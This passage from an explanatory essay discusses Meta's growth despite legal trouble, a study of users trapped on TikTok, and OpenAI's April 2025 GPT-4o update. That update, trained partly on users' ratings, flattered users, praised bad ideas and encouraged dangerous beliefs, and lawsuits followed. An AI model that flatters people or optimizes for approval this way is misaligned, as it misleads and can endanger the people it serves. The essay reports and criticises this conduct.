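Meta showed the same resilience in 2026, its worst year in court. Its revenue grew by 33% in the first quarter (Meta, 2026) and by 28% in the second, when advertisers paid 12% more per ad than a year earlier. Its second-quarter results include $2.4 billion in legal charges, about 4% of revenue. Growth in daily users of its apps slowed from 7% in the year to December 2025 to 3% in the year to June 2026. But 3.6 billion people already use at least one of the apps every day, so Meta may simply be running out of new users.

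Many users stay on platforms they would prefer didn't exist. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) offered American college students real money to deactivate their accounts. The average student wanted $59 to leave TikTok for a month if everyone else stayed, but would have paid $28 for everyone at the college to leave together. Students who dislike the platform still lose something by leaving alone, so the number who stay is a poor measure of how many approve of it. This makes customer backlash a weak restraint on such platforms, even when many users are dissatisfied.

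### A chatbot that learned to flatter

Chatbot companies can make the same mistake as feed companies if they train their models on what users like. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. Users soon posted conversations in which the model praised terrible ideas and encouraged people in dangerous beliefs. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

OpenAI explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check. The update did well in automated tests, and trial users liked it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. As with the sales pitches in *Moloch's Bargain*, training on approval raised the score but did damage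 that the score didn't measure.

This penalty came within days instead of years because anyone could see the flattery and share a screenshot of it, whereas users can't see what a ranked feed has left out. OpenAI could also restore the previous model at once, and it had its own reasons to do so because the flattery made ChatGPT less useful and embarrassed the company.

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, but restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days because so many users protested losing the warmer model. That month, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. Seven more lawsuits in November alleged that GPT-4o had encouraged delusions or suicide. The lawsuits concern the model in general, not only the withdrawn update. OpenAI denies responsibility.

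None of this slowed ChatGPT's growth. It had about 500 million weekly users at the time of the rollback, 800 million by October 2025 and 900 million by February 2026. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. He set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year, saying the company was under the greatest competitive pressure it had faced. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day and the company lost very little by dropping it.
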